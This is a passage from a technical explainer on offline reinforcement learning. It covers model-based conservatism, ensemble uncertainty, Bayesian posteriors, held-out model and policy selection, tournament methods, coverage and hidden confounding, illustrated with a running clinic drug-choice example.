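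*COMBO* (2021), by Yu, Kumar and colleagues, tries to do without uncertainty estimates, which they found inaccurate in some tasks. Their method lowers the estimated values of pairs that are more common in the model's simulations than in the log, and raises the values of pairs that are more common in the log. When the learner keeps a separate value for each pair, every update subtracts

β × ( ρ(s,a) − d(s,a) ) / d_f(s,a)

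where ρ is the frequency of the pair in simulations of the target policy, d is its frequency in the log, and d_f is its frequency in the mixture of real and simulated data used for training.

The paper proves that the resulting value is a lower bound on the true value if β is large enough. If the policy gives everyone drug B and the training mixture is half real and half simulated, the subtraction is about 2β for severe cases and 0.67β for mild ones, or 1.06β on average. The model overestimates this policy's value by 0.09, so the bound holds only if β is at least 0.085. That threshold is the unknown value error divided by 1.06, so although the method no longer uses an error estimator, choosing β still depends on how large the error is.

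Many earlier methods chose such settings by running policies in the true environment. *COMBO* instead picks, from a short list, the settings that give simulated pairs the lowest values relative to logged ones. A learner can do this with only a log, but a value that is low relative to the log may still be too high. The method performed well on tasks far from the data. In one robot task, the log came from policies trained to open a door, and the new goal was to close it. COMBO succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 66% for MOPO and 43% for MOReL.

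### Why an ensemble can agree and be wrong

Networks in an ensemble often disagree more where they have less data, so their disagreement is a natural sign of uncertainty. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained an ensemble on a log of one slot machine and used it to make predictions for a second machine that nobody had played. The networks' predictions differed about ten times as much for the second machine as for the first.

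Suppose the networks predict μ₁, μ₂ and so on for some quantity, with average μ̄, and let m be the truth. Then

average of (μᵢ − m)² = (μ̄ − m)² + average of (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The learner can compute only the last term, the disagreement. The other term on the right is the error the networks share, and it contains m.

The networks in a MOReL ensemble have the same design and train on the same log, and differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they process the data. At the clinic, any network flexible enough to match each group's recovery rate would predict 0.8 for severe cases on drug B, because four of the five patients recovered. Their disagreement would be zero, but their error would be 0.3. Training each network on a different random resample of the patients would help here, because the predictions would then have a standard deviation of about 0.18. Resampling would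 not help if every network left out the same important fact about the patients.

The log does not directly constrain the ensemble's predictions for an untried action, which depend on the networks' starting weights and on how the networks extrapolate from other actions. If the networks' design pulls them all towards the same answer for unfamiliar inputs, their predictions will agree even for a drug that nobody has taken.

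### Scores with a perfect model

If model error limits these methods, a perfect model should give the best results. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and leaving everything else unchanged. All uncertainty penalties are zero for a perfect model, so the methods that rely on them become the same procedure, and one set of runs covers them all. The table compares these runs with MOBILE, a leading penalty-based method, using its learned model. A score of 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert behaviour. "Medium" logs come from a half-trained policy, "mixed" logs from throughout its training, and "medium-expert" logs from a half-trained and a fully trained policy.

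| Simulated robot and log | MOBILE, learned model | Same method, true model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

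The cause is that these programs simulate only a few steps at a time from states in the log, because model errors build up over long simulations. They then move each value estimate f(s,a) towards r + γf(s′,π). Some states can appear only at the end of a simulation. The programs use their value estimates for these "edge-of-reach" states to update others, but never update the estimates themselves. Those estimates remain whatever the network produces, and the search for a better policy favours states whose estimates are too high.

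In the two-visit example, drug B cures severe patients half the time at each visit, so the true value is 0.75. Suppose the model is exactly right, but every simulation stops after one visit and the log contains no second visits. If the network's initial value for a second visit is 0.9, the estimate for the whole treatment is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and further training doesn't correct it.

Sims and colleagues confirmed this explanation in a simple environment where an agent moves in two dimensions. With the true model and simulations of 10 steps instead of the full 30, the value estimates grew without limit and the policy ignored the rewards. Correcting the values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem completely. In the robot tasks, the estimates grew so large that they implied rewards of around 100 million, while the rewards in the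 simulations stayed below 10.

Zero model error at every step therefore does not guarantee a correct value estimate. The value-error formula concerns J_P̂(π), the policy's actual value in the model, which may differ from the number a program reports. The learner cannot detect model error on its own, but it can detect this discrepancy by simulating complete treatments in its model and comparing the average result (0.75 in the example) with its estimate (0.95).

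Sims and colleagues also argue that the penalties worked on the benchmarks mainly by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the data, where the networks also disagree, so a penalty on disagreement keeps the policy away from them. Their own method, RAVL, drops the model penalty, trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate. It works with either the learned or the true model. They caution that the learned models for these benchmarks are already very accurate. Where models are worse, a learner would face both model error and the edge-of-reach problem.

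### A posterior over environments

Bayesian statistics offers a more principled account of doubt. The learner starts with a prior, a probability for each possible environment m, and multiplies it by the probability that m would have produced the log. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, the result is the posterior. If the learner predicts a value Ĵ for a policy, its expected error is

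the average of |Ĵ − J_m(π)| over environments m drawn from the posterior

This contains no unknown quantities. The true environment has been replaced by an average over candidates.

The Bayesian estimate of error is sensible where there are some data. Suppose the clinic begins by treating every recovery rate for severe cases on drug B as equally likely. After four recoveries in five patients, the posterior has a mean of 0.71 and a standard deviation of 0.16. The predicted value of giving everyone drug B is then 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and drug B has a 23% probability of being worse than drug A for severe cases. The learner still wrongly favors drug B, but anyone reading these figures would want more evidence before switching. With another thousand patients on drug B, almost any reasonable prior would lead to nearly the same estimate.

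Now return to the log of 1,000 patients who all received drug A. The probability of this log does not depend on drug B's cure rate. If the prior treats the two drugs as unrelated, the posterior for drug B is therefore identical to the prior:

| Prior belief about drug B | Predicted cure rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| As if 90 of 100 earlier patients had recovered | 0.90 | 0.03 |
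| As if 10 of 100 earlier patients had recovered | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The optimist and the pessimist in the last two rows have the same log and both report a small error, but at least one of them is wrong by 0.4 or more, which is over thirteen of their standard deviations.

A prior can also link the two drugs, as the pharmacologist's assumption did. If 600 of the 1,000 patients recovered and the clinic believes that the two cure rates differ by about 0.05, the estimate for drug B is 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The estimate comes mostly from the log, but the standard deviation comes from the clinic's belief, so more data on drug A cannot reduce it.

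The expected error is still meaningful. If environments occurred with the frequencies in the prior, the reported errors would be right on average. A prior also lets a doctor who has to choose today use evidence from outside the log. But the Bayesian estimate comes with no guarantee for the particular environment the clinic is in.

### What the recent guarantees assume

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the posterior to predict how a policy will perform. Their program approximates the posterior with an ensemble, simulates the policy in each member, and reports the median return. They also bound the learner's regret, meaning how far its policy falls short of the best one:

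regret ≤ 2 × (largest possible regret) × √( 1 − exp( −I / (1 − γ) ) )

Here I is the "posterior information loss", the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true environment and one drawn from the posterior, under the policy that makes it largest. The bound guarantees low regret only when I is very small. With γ = 0.99, even an I of 0.001 gives a bound equal to 62% of the largest possible regret.

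Fellows and colleagues describe I as computable from offline data, but its definition contains the true environment and averages over the states that a policy would visit there. For the usual kind of neural network model, I is the sum of a squared prediction error and the posterior variance. They estimate the squared error on the log, so the estimate reflects the states that the logging policy visited. At the clinic, the average squared model error is 0.000045 over the log but 0.027, or 600 times as large, under the policy of giving everyone drug B.

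Comparing the two parts can still reveal bias without any new trials. If the squared error on the log is much larger than the variance, the posterior is what Fellows and colleagues call "confident but biased". In tests on data they had collected to cover a wide range of behaviour, the approach predicted returns well. Its average error was 120 on one simulated robot, counting only the data sets that passed this comparison, and 70 on another, while fitted Q-evaluation had errors of 470 and 550. Fellows and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are inherently biased when coverage is limited, and they rely on a rise in the ensemble's variance to signal the problem. They also prove that regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for a log of N records, but the theorem assumes a smooth family of models with a fixed number of parameters. It also holds only when N is large enough, and its constant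 is unknown.

A more cautious use of the posterior gives extra weight to models that predict low values. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, draw an ensemble of models from the prior, keep those that predict the lowest values, and give the most weight to the lowest. They prove that the result is a lower bound on the true value, up to a small term that disappears if only the lowest model is kept. The proof requires the true environment to be one of the models drawn, so they say the prior must contain knowledge of the environment. They argue that good data coverage and a large pool of models make the proof's requirement realistic.

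But the bound is sensitive to the difference between an accurate model and the true one. Suppose the true environment is missing from the ensemble with probability δ. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the worst-case allowance for this stays below 1 only if δ is less than about one in two million. For example, if the models drawn give an untried drug cure rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and the true rate is 0.1, even the most pessimistic model overestimates the cure rate.

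### The average case against the worst case

Ni and colleagues question whether a learner should be pessimistic. In their example of two slot machines, the logged machine pays out half the time and nobody has played the other. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays the first machine. A Bayesian agent, which maximizes its average return over the posterior, tries the second machine for a while and then settles on the better one. Suppose each agent plays 100 times and the Bayesian agent spends its first ten plays on the second machine. The Bayesian agent averages 0.46 per play if the second machine pays out 10% of the time and 0.90 if it pays out 90% of the time, while the penalized agent averages 0.50 in either case.

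This argument is strong when a few bad outcomes are tolerable. The gain comes from what the agent learns after it starts acting, so it does not make the prediction from the log more reliable. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing the penalties back where safety is critical.

Their program also avoids much of the edge-of-reach problem by simulating for hundreds of steps. With γ = 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a simulation has a weight of 0.90 in the total after 10 steps, but less than 0.01 after 500. The program stops a simulation once its 100 networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. When Ni and colleagues made it stop earlier, at a level of disagreement that a tenth of the logged pairs exceed, the average score over 12 robot data sets fell from 80 to 23.

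With the longer simulations, the score of 80 was close to the 84 of the best pessimistic method. Results were weaker on logs with a narrow range of behaviour, where the program was among the best on only 3 of 15 data sets. On one of these, adding a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106, but the best penalty size varied across data sets. Ni and colleagues chose two other settings separately for each data set by running the finished policies in the true environment. This is common practice in such comparisons, but a clinic with only its log would need another way to choose them.

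## Choosing among models and policies with held-out logs

A clinic that cannot try out policies still has to choose a penalty size, a network design and, eventually, one policy out of many. Elsewhere in machine learning, people make such choices by holding out part of the data and picking the candidate that does best on it. Practitioners do the same with logs, even when they cannot certify their estimation error. A rough comparison is better than a guess, and the clinic doesn't need to know how wrong each candidate is as long as it can tell which one is best.

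The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared algorithms on 49 data sets, and tuning their settings reversed the ranking of two well-known algorithms.

A learner with only a log may rank candidates by a number that its program already reports. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) trains policies for holding buses at stops under many different settings, and ranks them by the average value estimate each program reports at the end of training. This favours candidates whose estimates are too high. Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, report an experiment in which choosing among candidates using the training data failed for this reason.

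### Predicting, evaluating and ranking

The easiest of three uses for held-out data is to score one-step predictions against the recorded outcomes, but this can favor a wrong model over the true one. Suppose a patient's blood pressure rises or falls by one unit with equal probability. A common way to score a simulator is to draw a next state from it and take the squared distance to the recorded one. The true model scores 2 on average, because two independent draws are equally likely to agree or to be two units apart. A wrong model that always predicts no change gets the better score of 1. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes this bias. Scoring the probability that the model assigned to the recorded outcome avoids it, but many simulators do not report probabilities.

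Estimating a policy's value is harder, because the held-out rows still come from the doctors' policy.

An evaluator can rank policies perfectly even if its value estimates are wrong, for example if it overstates every policy's value by 0.1. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore judge evaluators by how well their rankings match the true one, and by how far the top-ranked policy's value falls below that of the best candidate. But errors that differ between policies can reverse the order, as they did when the clinic's model ranked giving everyone drug B above the doctors' policy.

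### A perfect score and an untried drug

Suppose all 20,000 patients had received drug A, and it cured every mild case and no severe one. A model fitted on half of them predicts all 10,000 held-out outcomes correctly. The clinic can then be 95% confident that the model's error rate on such patients is below 0.03%.

Two models can make these same predictions for drug A even if one predicts that drug B cures everyone and the other predicts that it cures no one. Both have perfect held-out scores, but their estimates of the value of giving everyone drug B are 1 and 0, so at least one is badly wrong.

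The held-out half becomes useful once it contains a little evidence about drug B. With the original log, the model estimated that 0.8 of severe cases recover on drug B, when the true rate was 0.5. Suppose a second model estimates 0.5 and agrees with the first about everything else. The clinic picks the model with the smaller squared error on the held-out half, which contains five severe patients on drug B. It picks the wrong model only if at least four of the five recover, which happens 19% of the time. The check usually works, even though the expected difference between the two overall scores is only 0.000045, and rounding the scores to three decimal places would hide it.

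### Fitted Q evaluation, step by step

To value a policy that differs from the doctors', many researchers use *fitted Q evaluation*. It works backwards from the end of treatment:

1. Start with an estimate of zero for every state and action.
2. For each row of the log, compute a target: the recorded reward plus γ times the current estimate at the next state, averaged over the actions that the target policy might choose there.
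3. Fit a new estimate that predicts these targets from the state and the action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once for every step of the horizon.
5. Average the final estimate over the first states in the log, using the target policy's actions.

In the two-visit example, drug B cures half the severe patients at each visit, so the true value is 0.75. After one round, the estimate for these patients is 0.5. In the second round, the target is 1 for patients who recovered and 0.5 for those who did not, so the average is 0.75, which matches the true value.

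The method doesn't need logging probabilities. It can also combine fragments of different patients' histories, so it avoids the exponential growth in data that importance sampling needs as histories get longer. However, the logged data must cover the policy, and the function class must be suitable, which normally means Bellman complete.

It also has its own settings, such as the number of rounds, network size and training length. Tang and Wiens used 20 rounds and a network with 1,000 hidden units, and they clipped every target to the range of possible returns. Evaluating 96 candidate policies this way requires fitting 1,920 networks, so they suggest first shortening the list with an evaluator that needs less computation.

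Ordinary validation cannot settle these choices, because each round's targets come from the previous round's network. A network that is too simple may give nearly everyone the same value. The next round's targets then vary less and are easier to predict, so a low held-out error may only mean that the targets have lost information. In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) found no clear way to tune the network for fitted Q evaluation and kept its size fixed.

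Other evaluators have the same problem. Importance sampling usually needs a fitted model of what the doctors do. Analysts often "soften" the target policy by pretending that it takes some other action 1% of the time, so that fewer records get zero weight. A learned model needs a limit on the length of its simulations. Analysts can base this limit on past hospital stays, but it may be wrong for a policy that changes how long patients stay.

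Liu, Zhao and colleagues ask, if evaluators tune the learning algorithms, "who tunes their hyperparameters?" Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, likewise write that using an evaluator only moves the burden of selection to the evaluator. To check an evaluator directly, the clinic would need policies whose true values it knows. The log supplies one such policy, the doctors' own. An evaluator that gets this policy's value wrong is suspect, but getting it right is only the easiest test, because the log covers the doctors' policy best.

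### How candidates can test one another

Suppose several evaluators, or one evaluator with several settings, produce different value estimates for the same policy. Because of the double-sampling problem, we can't simply choose the estimate with the lowest observed score. Tournament methods avoid this problem by using the candidates to test one another.

In the earlier example of a two-week treatment, the correct values were 0.5 at the start, 1 for improved patients and 0 for the others, but an incorrect estimate of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 had a better observed score.

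Xie and Jiang introduced the Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT) in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020). For each pair of candidates, BVFT rounds their values and groups logged rows whose rounded values match under both candidates. Within each group, it averages the reward plus a candidate's estimated value of the next state, then compares the average with that candidate's value for the group. Averaging before squaring the difference largely cancels the noise. The groups can be large even if no two patients have the same record.

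In the example, the groups are the three stages of treatment. The averages are 0.5, 1 and 0 for both candidates. These averages match the correct estimate exactly but differ from the rival by 0.25 in two of the three groups.

Each candidate's final score is its worst result over all pairings. *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a simple version of the guarantee for BVFT's original task, finding the value function of the best possible policy. If that function is on the list and the log covers every state-action pair, it alone scores zero. Every false candidate scores above zero because BVFT also pairs it with the true one, and this works without anyone knowing in advance which candidate is true.

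BVFT also has a setting, which is how coarsely it rounds. If the grid is too fine, every group contains a single row and the method reduces to the observed score. It also needs many records, because halving the error can take sixteen times as many.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues replaced the grouping with a simpler test called LSTD-Tournament. It uses the unsquared gap in each row, f(s,a) − r − γf(s′,π), which averages out to the Bellman error. The rival's gaps of −0.25 for improved patients and 0.25 for the others cancel in a plain average over the log, so LSTD-Tournament multiplies each gap by the value that some candidate assigns to the row before averaging. With the correct candidate's values of 1 and 0 as multipliers, the rival's average is −0.0625. Each candidate's score is its largest such average in absolute value.

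*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, October 2026) proposes pairwise Bellman validation, which uses the difference between two candidates as the multiplier instead. If Δ(s,a) is the difference between an estimate and the true value function, then Δ itself is a good multiplier for exposing the error. The difference between the estimate and a nearly true candidate is close to Δ, so the method can still work when no candidate is exactly right. It also subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between the candidates, which stops a very bad candidate from spoiling the score of a good one it is compared with.

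With an unlimited log, the scores in the example are as follows, and lower is better:

| Estimate | Observed score | BVFT, squared | LSTD-Tournament | Pairwise Bellman validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.0625 | 0.023 |

### The unknown terms in the guarantees

All three tournaments select the right estimate here, but it was among the candidates. In another earlier example, every patient was unique and a coin flip had fixed each patient's outcome in advance. An estimate of 0.5 for everyone in that example passes all these tests unless another candidate can predict the outcomes better than chance.

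The finite-sample guarantees also contain quantities that the learner may not know:

| Method | What the list must contain | Other unknown terms |
|---|---|---|
| BVFT | The true value function | A stronger coverage condition than a finite C_π |
| LSTD-Tournament | The true value function | σ, which measures how well the log separates the true candidate from its rivals |
| Regression among candidate models | The true environment | The average of d^π/d^D under the target policy |
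| Pairwise Bellman validation | Nothing in particular | κ, which links Bellman errors to value errors, and the Bellman error of the best candidate |

For LSTD-Tournament, the error in the chosen estimate of J(π) is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(24 V_max³ / σ) × √( ln(8m/δ) / n )

where m is the number of candidates and n the number of rows. The definition of σ refers to the true candidate, but the learner can estimate the same quantity for every pair and use the smallest. The main remaining assumption is then that the true value function is on the list. The bound is loose, though. With values between 0 and 1, ten candidates, 10,000 rows and a σ of 0.1, it is 6.5, and it would take about 170 million rows to bring it down to 0.05. It also gets worse as two candidates become more alike, which is when the choice matters least.

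When the candidates are whole models of the environment, Liu, Zhao and colleagues can avoid assuming Bellman completeness. For each value estimate, every model on the list predicts the average of the reward plus the next value. If the true environment is on the list, one of these predictions is right, and they can search for it by regression on the log. The error bound still includes the coverage term. For the policy of giving everyone drug B, the average of d^π/d^D is about 181, mostly because of the severe cases. With ten models and 10,000 patients, the bound on the value error is more than 4, even though values range only from 0 to 1.

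Van der Laan and colleagues bound the error of the chosen estimate, averaged over the logged population, by

error of the best candidate + (2/κ) × Bellman error of the best candidate + (c/κ) × √( ln(12K/δ) / n )

for K candidates, independent rows and a constant c. This is an oracle bound in Alquier's sense, because the learner does not know how good the best candidate is. If the target policy itself produced the log, κ is at least 1 − γ. Otherwise κ depends on the true environment and may be zero. One simple condition that keeps it positive, which they describe as overly strong, limits how much more common a state-action pair can become after one further step under the target policy. With γ = 0.99, no pair may become more than 1.02 times as common.

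They also offer a version that avoids κ by weighting each row by d^π/d^D. The learner must then estimate these ratios and choose among the estimates with a second tournament. The new bound multiplies errors in the estimated ratios by (1 − γ)^(−3/2), which is 1,000 when γ is 0.99.

Lee and colleagues select a class of functions instead of a finished estimate. Given a sequence of classes, each containing the one before, their method does nearly as well as if it had been given the smallest Bellman complete class in the sequence. So a log can help find a complete class if the sequence contains one and the log covers everything that any policy could reach. They also cite an earlier proof that, in general, no offline method can do as well as one that is given the best class in advance.

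### Why choosing can be as hard as evaluating

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, finding the best policy is no easier than measuring how good each one is. Their proof shows how to turn any reliable method for selecting policies into a method for evaluating them.

Suppose the clinic had a selector that, from any list of policies, picks one within 0.02 of the best at least 99% of the time. To evaluate the policy of giving everyone drug B, the clinic invents a first decision, a choice between stopping with a fixed reward of r and going on to treatment with drug B. Since the clinic made up the reward, it can add rows for this decision to the log without learning anything about patients.

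It begins with r = 0.5. The true value of the treatment is 0.78, so the selector chooses treatment, and the clinic learns that the value is at least 0.48. With r = 0.75 the selector chooses treatment again. With r = 0.875 it chooses the fixed reward, so the value is at most 0.895. Each choice halves the remaining range. After six choices the range is less than 0.016 wide, and its midpoint is within 0.03 of the true value. The chances of error over the six choices add up to at most 6%.

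No selector can therefore need far fewer records than every evaluator, because the selector could itself be used as an evaluator. Conversely, an evaluator accurate to within 0.01 for every candidate can pick a policy within 0.02 of the best. Worst-case results for evaluation thus carry over to selection. With A actions and H steps, the number of histories must grow roughly as A^(H−1)/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall. Two actions, 20 steps and a shortfall of 0.1 require on the order of 50 million histories.

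Some selection problems are still easy. If all the candidates are equally good, any choice is right, even when their value is hard to estimate. But the clinic's question resembles the hard case. The director knows the value of the doctors' policy to within 1.4 points and wants to know whether a new policy would beat it.

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues also propose a selector based on Bellman errors, which can need fewer records than evaluating every policy. Each candidate consists of a value estimate and the policy that takes the action with the highest estimated value. For each candidate, the method fits a network to predict the one-step gap from the state and action, then uses the predictions to estimate the squared Bellman error. Unlike the targets in fitted Q evaluation, the gaps stay fixed while the learner compares networks, so the learner can validly use held-out data to choose the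 network's size.

The method needs fewer records when the gaps are easy to predict. If a candidate is nearly correct, its average gap is close to zero everywhere, a function that even a small network can represent. If the environment has no randomness, the learner can skip the regression and square the gaps directly.

The guarantee has two conditions. The log must cover the best possible policy as well as all the candidates, with a ratio of at most C. At least one candidate must also have a small squared Bellman error, ε_sub. The chosen policy then falls short of the best candidate by at most

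2H √( C (ε_sub + ε_est) )

where ε_est is the estimation error, which shrinks as the log grows. The other term does not shrink. With H = 10, C = 4 and ε_sub = 0.0001, the bound is 0.4 even with unlimited data. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that a learner often cannot verify that a nearly optimal candidate is on the list. They give an example in which one candidate is the correct value function multiplied by 100 and the other is the correct function plus some noise. The first leads to the best policy, because multiplying by 100 does not change which action has the highest value, but the method picks the second because its Bellman error is lower.

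### Repeated splits

Dividing a small log in two adds another source of error. Suppose only four of 200 recorded histories ended well. In about 12% of random splits into equal halves, all four land in the same half, which leaves no successes in either the training data or the evaluation data.

Nie and colleagues recommend splitting the log in half at random several times. For each split, they train every combination of algorithm and settings on one half and evaluate the resulting policy on the other. They then choose the combination with the highest average score and retrain it on the whole log. They prove that in some environments, selecting on a single split has a substantial probability of choosing an inferior combination, with a loss in value proportional to V_max, while averaging over more splits converges on the best one. In a sepsis simulator with 1,000 patients, two splits led to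 a policy worth 2.40 and five splits to one worth 6.75; the best available policy was worth 7.86.

Ordinary cross-validation, which divides the log into separate parts and holds out each in turn, did worse in that test. With five parts, each evaluation uses only a fifth of the patients. Holding out one patient at a time fails completely with the version of importance sampling that divides by the sum of the weights, because the single weight cancels and the estimate is just that patient's outcome under the doctors' policy.

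Repeated splitting keeps the result from depending on one random split, but it doesn't fill gaps in the log. If nobody in the log received drug B, no split contains a patient who did. An evaluator's bias is also likely to recur in every split, so averaging over splits doesn't remove it.

Retraining on all the data creates a further difficulty, because the held-out scores belong to models trained on half of it. A flexible model may lose to a simple one with 5,000 patients and win with 10,000. *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction* (Jain, Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) shows that this problem can persist in larger logs if the number of measurements per patient grows in proportion to the number of patients. Its method trains on all the data and corrects for each patient's influence on the model's prediction for that patient. The proofs cover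 single decisions, normally distributed measurements and known logging probabilities that are the same for every patient.

### Reusing one validation set

The highest held-out estimate usually overstates the policy's true value. Suppose 100 policies all have a true value of 0.80, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest estimate will be about 0.85 on average. The correction for many candidates that worked for prediction error also works here if each estimate has a valid interval and the clinic fixes the list of policies in advance, which rules out adjusting the settings and trying again after seeing the scores.

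Extreme importance weights make the problem much worse. In the earlier case of 20 binary decisions and 1,000 random histories, a single successful history that matched a policy's actions gave an estimate of roughly 1,000. Such a match is very rare for any one policy, but among 1,000 policies that each follow a different sequence of actions, the chance that at least one has a match like this is more than one in three, and that policy will be selected.

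Evaluating the selected policy on a third part of the log, used only once, removes the bias from selection. Nie and colleagues' procedure does not set aside such a part, and they note that it does not accurately estimate the final policy's value. Jain and colleagues prove that when the training data is reused for evaluation, a doubly robust estimate can converge to the wrong value after a single training step, even with the correct logging probabilities.

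### What held-out rows can rule out

Held-out data are best at exposing overfitting. Suppose a model copies the outcome of the most similar patient in the fitting half. It makes no errors on that half, but it is wrong about 27% of the time on the held-out half, compared with 19% for the clinic's original model. With 10,000 held-out patients, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same comparison works for any two models on the kinds of patients and treatments common in the log.

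Held-out rows can also show that a value estimate is wrong, for example when it exceeds the largest possible return. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues use a version of this check to exclude any policy for which fitted Q evaluation diverges, although such a policy might be good.

The multipliers in the tournaments can also be used to test a value function. If the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next, the true value function has an average gap of zero for every multiplier. In the two-week example, the rival's average was −0.0625. With 10,000 independent held-out rows and a multiplier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.027, so the clinic can reject the rival with 95% confidence without knowing P. An average close to zero would not have shown that the rival was right, because a different multiplier might still have given an average further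 from zero.

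## Which assumptions a log can test

Most of the methods so far can bound a value error under some assumption, for example that the log covers the target policy, that the doctors acted only on facts they recorded, or that a model's error changes little between similar cases. If the log could confirm these assumptions, the learner could certify its own error.

### Coverage beyond the logged states

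Part of coverage is easy to check if a computer chose the logged actions and stored the probabilities it used. The learner can then compare π(a|s) with π_D(a|s) in every state in the log. A very large ratio π(a|s)/π_D(a|s), or a small effective sample size, suggests that the log contains little evidence about the target policy.

The log also contains some information about the state-action pairs that are missing from it. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Under the same logging policy, the share of new visits that will fall on pairs absent from the log is roughly

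(number of pairs that appear exactly once) / (number of records)

If 40 pairs appear exactly once in 1,000 independent records, the estimated unseen share is 40/1,000, or 4%. A pair with probability p has an np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ chance of appearing exactly once in n records. Adding this up over all pairs and dividing by n gives the estimate's expected value, Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term is the chance that n − 1 records all miss the pair and a new record then falls on it. The sum is therefore the expected unseen share for a log of n − 1 records, which is almost the same as for n.

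The learner can certify this share by splitting 20,000 independent records in half and counting how many in one half fall on pairs absent from the other. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

But this certificate applies to the logging policy, and a target policy may lead to different states. Suppose patients make three visits. At each of the first two, a computer prescribes drug B with probability 0.2 and drug A otherwise. At the third, everyone gets the same follow-up treatment. Patients who took drug B twice develop complications that differ from person to person, so no two of them are in the same state at the third visit. All other patients fall into a few common states.

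Among 1,000 patients, about 40 take drug B twice, so about 40 third-visit pairs appear exactly once and the estimated unseen share is 4%. That estimate is right for the computer's policy, but under a policy of always giving drug B, almost every third visit would involve a pair that is not in the log. Comparing action probabilities does not reveal this, because the ratio never exceeds 5 in any state.

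The stored probabilities do limit the unseen share. After two decisions, a state can be at most 5 × 5 = 25 times as common under the target policy as in the log, so the unseen share is at most 25 × 4% = 100%, which rules nothing out. With more decisions the limit grows exponentially, as does the amount of data importance sampling needs.

A learner could find a tighter limit if it knew P, which determines where the actions lead. If every pair that the policy can reach appears many times in the log, the learner can estimate P well enough. Otherwise, theorists usually assume a limit. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, assume that the learner knows an upper bound on the coverage ratio of an optimal policy before it has found that policy.

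### A hidden cause that reverses the ranking

Good coverage does not help if doctors acted on something they did not write down. Suppose half of the clinic's severe patients are frail. The doctors can see who is frail, but the log does not record it:

| | Robust patients | Frail patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the doctor prescribes drug B | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of recovery on drug A | 90% | 50% |
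| Chance of recovery on drug B | 80% | 40% |

Drug A's recovery rate is ten percentage points higher than drug B's for both frail and robust patients. If every severe patient got drug A, 70% would recover, compared with 60% if they all got drug B. But nine in ten of the logged patients on drug A are frail, and nine in ten of those on drug B are robust. The logged recovery rates are therefore 54% on drug A and 76% on drug B, which makes drug B look better by 22 points.

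More patients would only make these misleading percentages more precise. The log would have the same distribution in a clinic where frailty makes no difference, doctors choose by tossing a coin, and the true cure rates are 54% for drug A and 76% for drug B. The director should choose drug B in that clinic and drug A in the original one, but again can't tell from the log which clinic the data came from, even though each drug has half the patients.

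Importance sampling gives the wrong answer too. The learner estimates from the log that doctors prescribe drug B half the time, so it gives each patient on drug B a weight of 2 and arrives at 76%. The correct weights are 1.11 for robust patients and 10 for frail ones, which would give 60%, but the learner cannot tell which patients are frail.

RL Theory's *17. Introduction*, a set of lecture notes, gives an extreme example in which one action succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, but an unrecorded variable determines both the logged action and its result, so that every logged action succeeds. The notes add that this problem disappears if whoever chose the actions recorded both the decisions and the information behind them, which leaves only coverage to worry about. Even an engineered system can fail to meet this condition, for instance if one component overrides the chosen action and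 nobody logs the override.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts two research traditions. Economists mostly study records of choices that people made for their own reasons, so they worry constantly about hidden causes. Reinforcement learning researchers have usually run their own simulators, where they could choose every action. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that reinforcement learning methods often rely on the unstated assumption that there are no hidden causes.

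### A range for each strength of hidden influence

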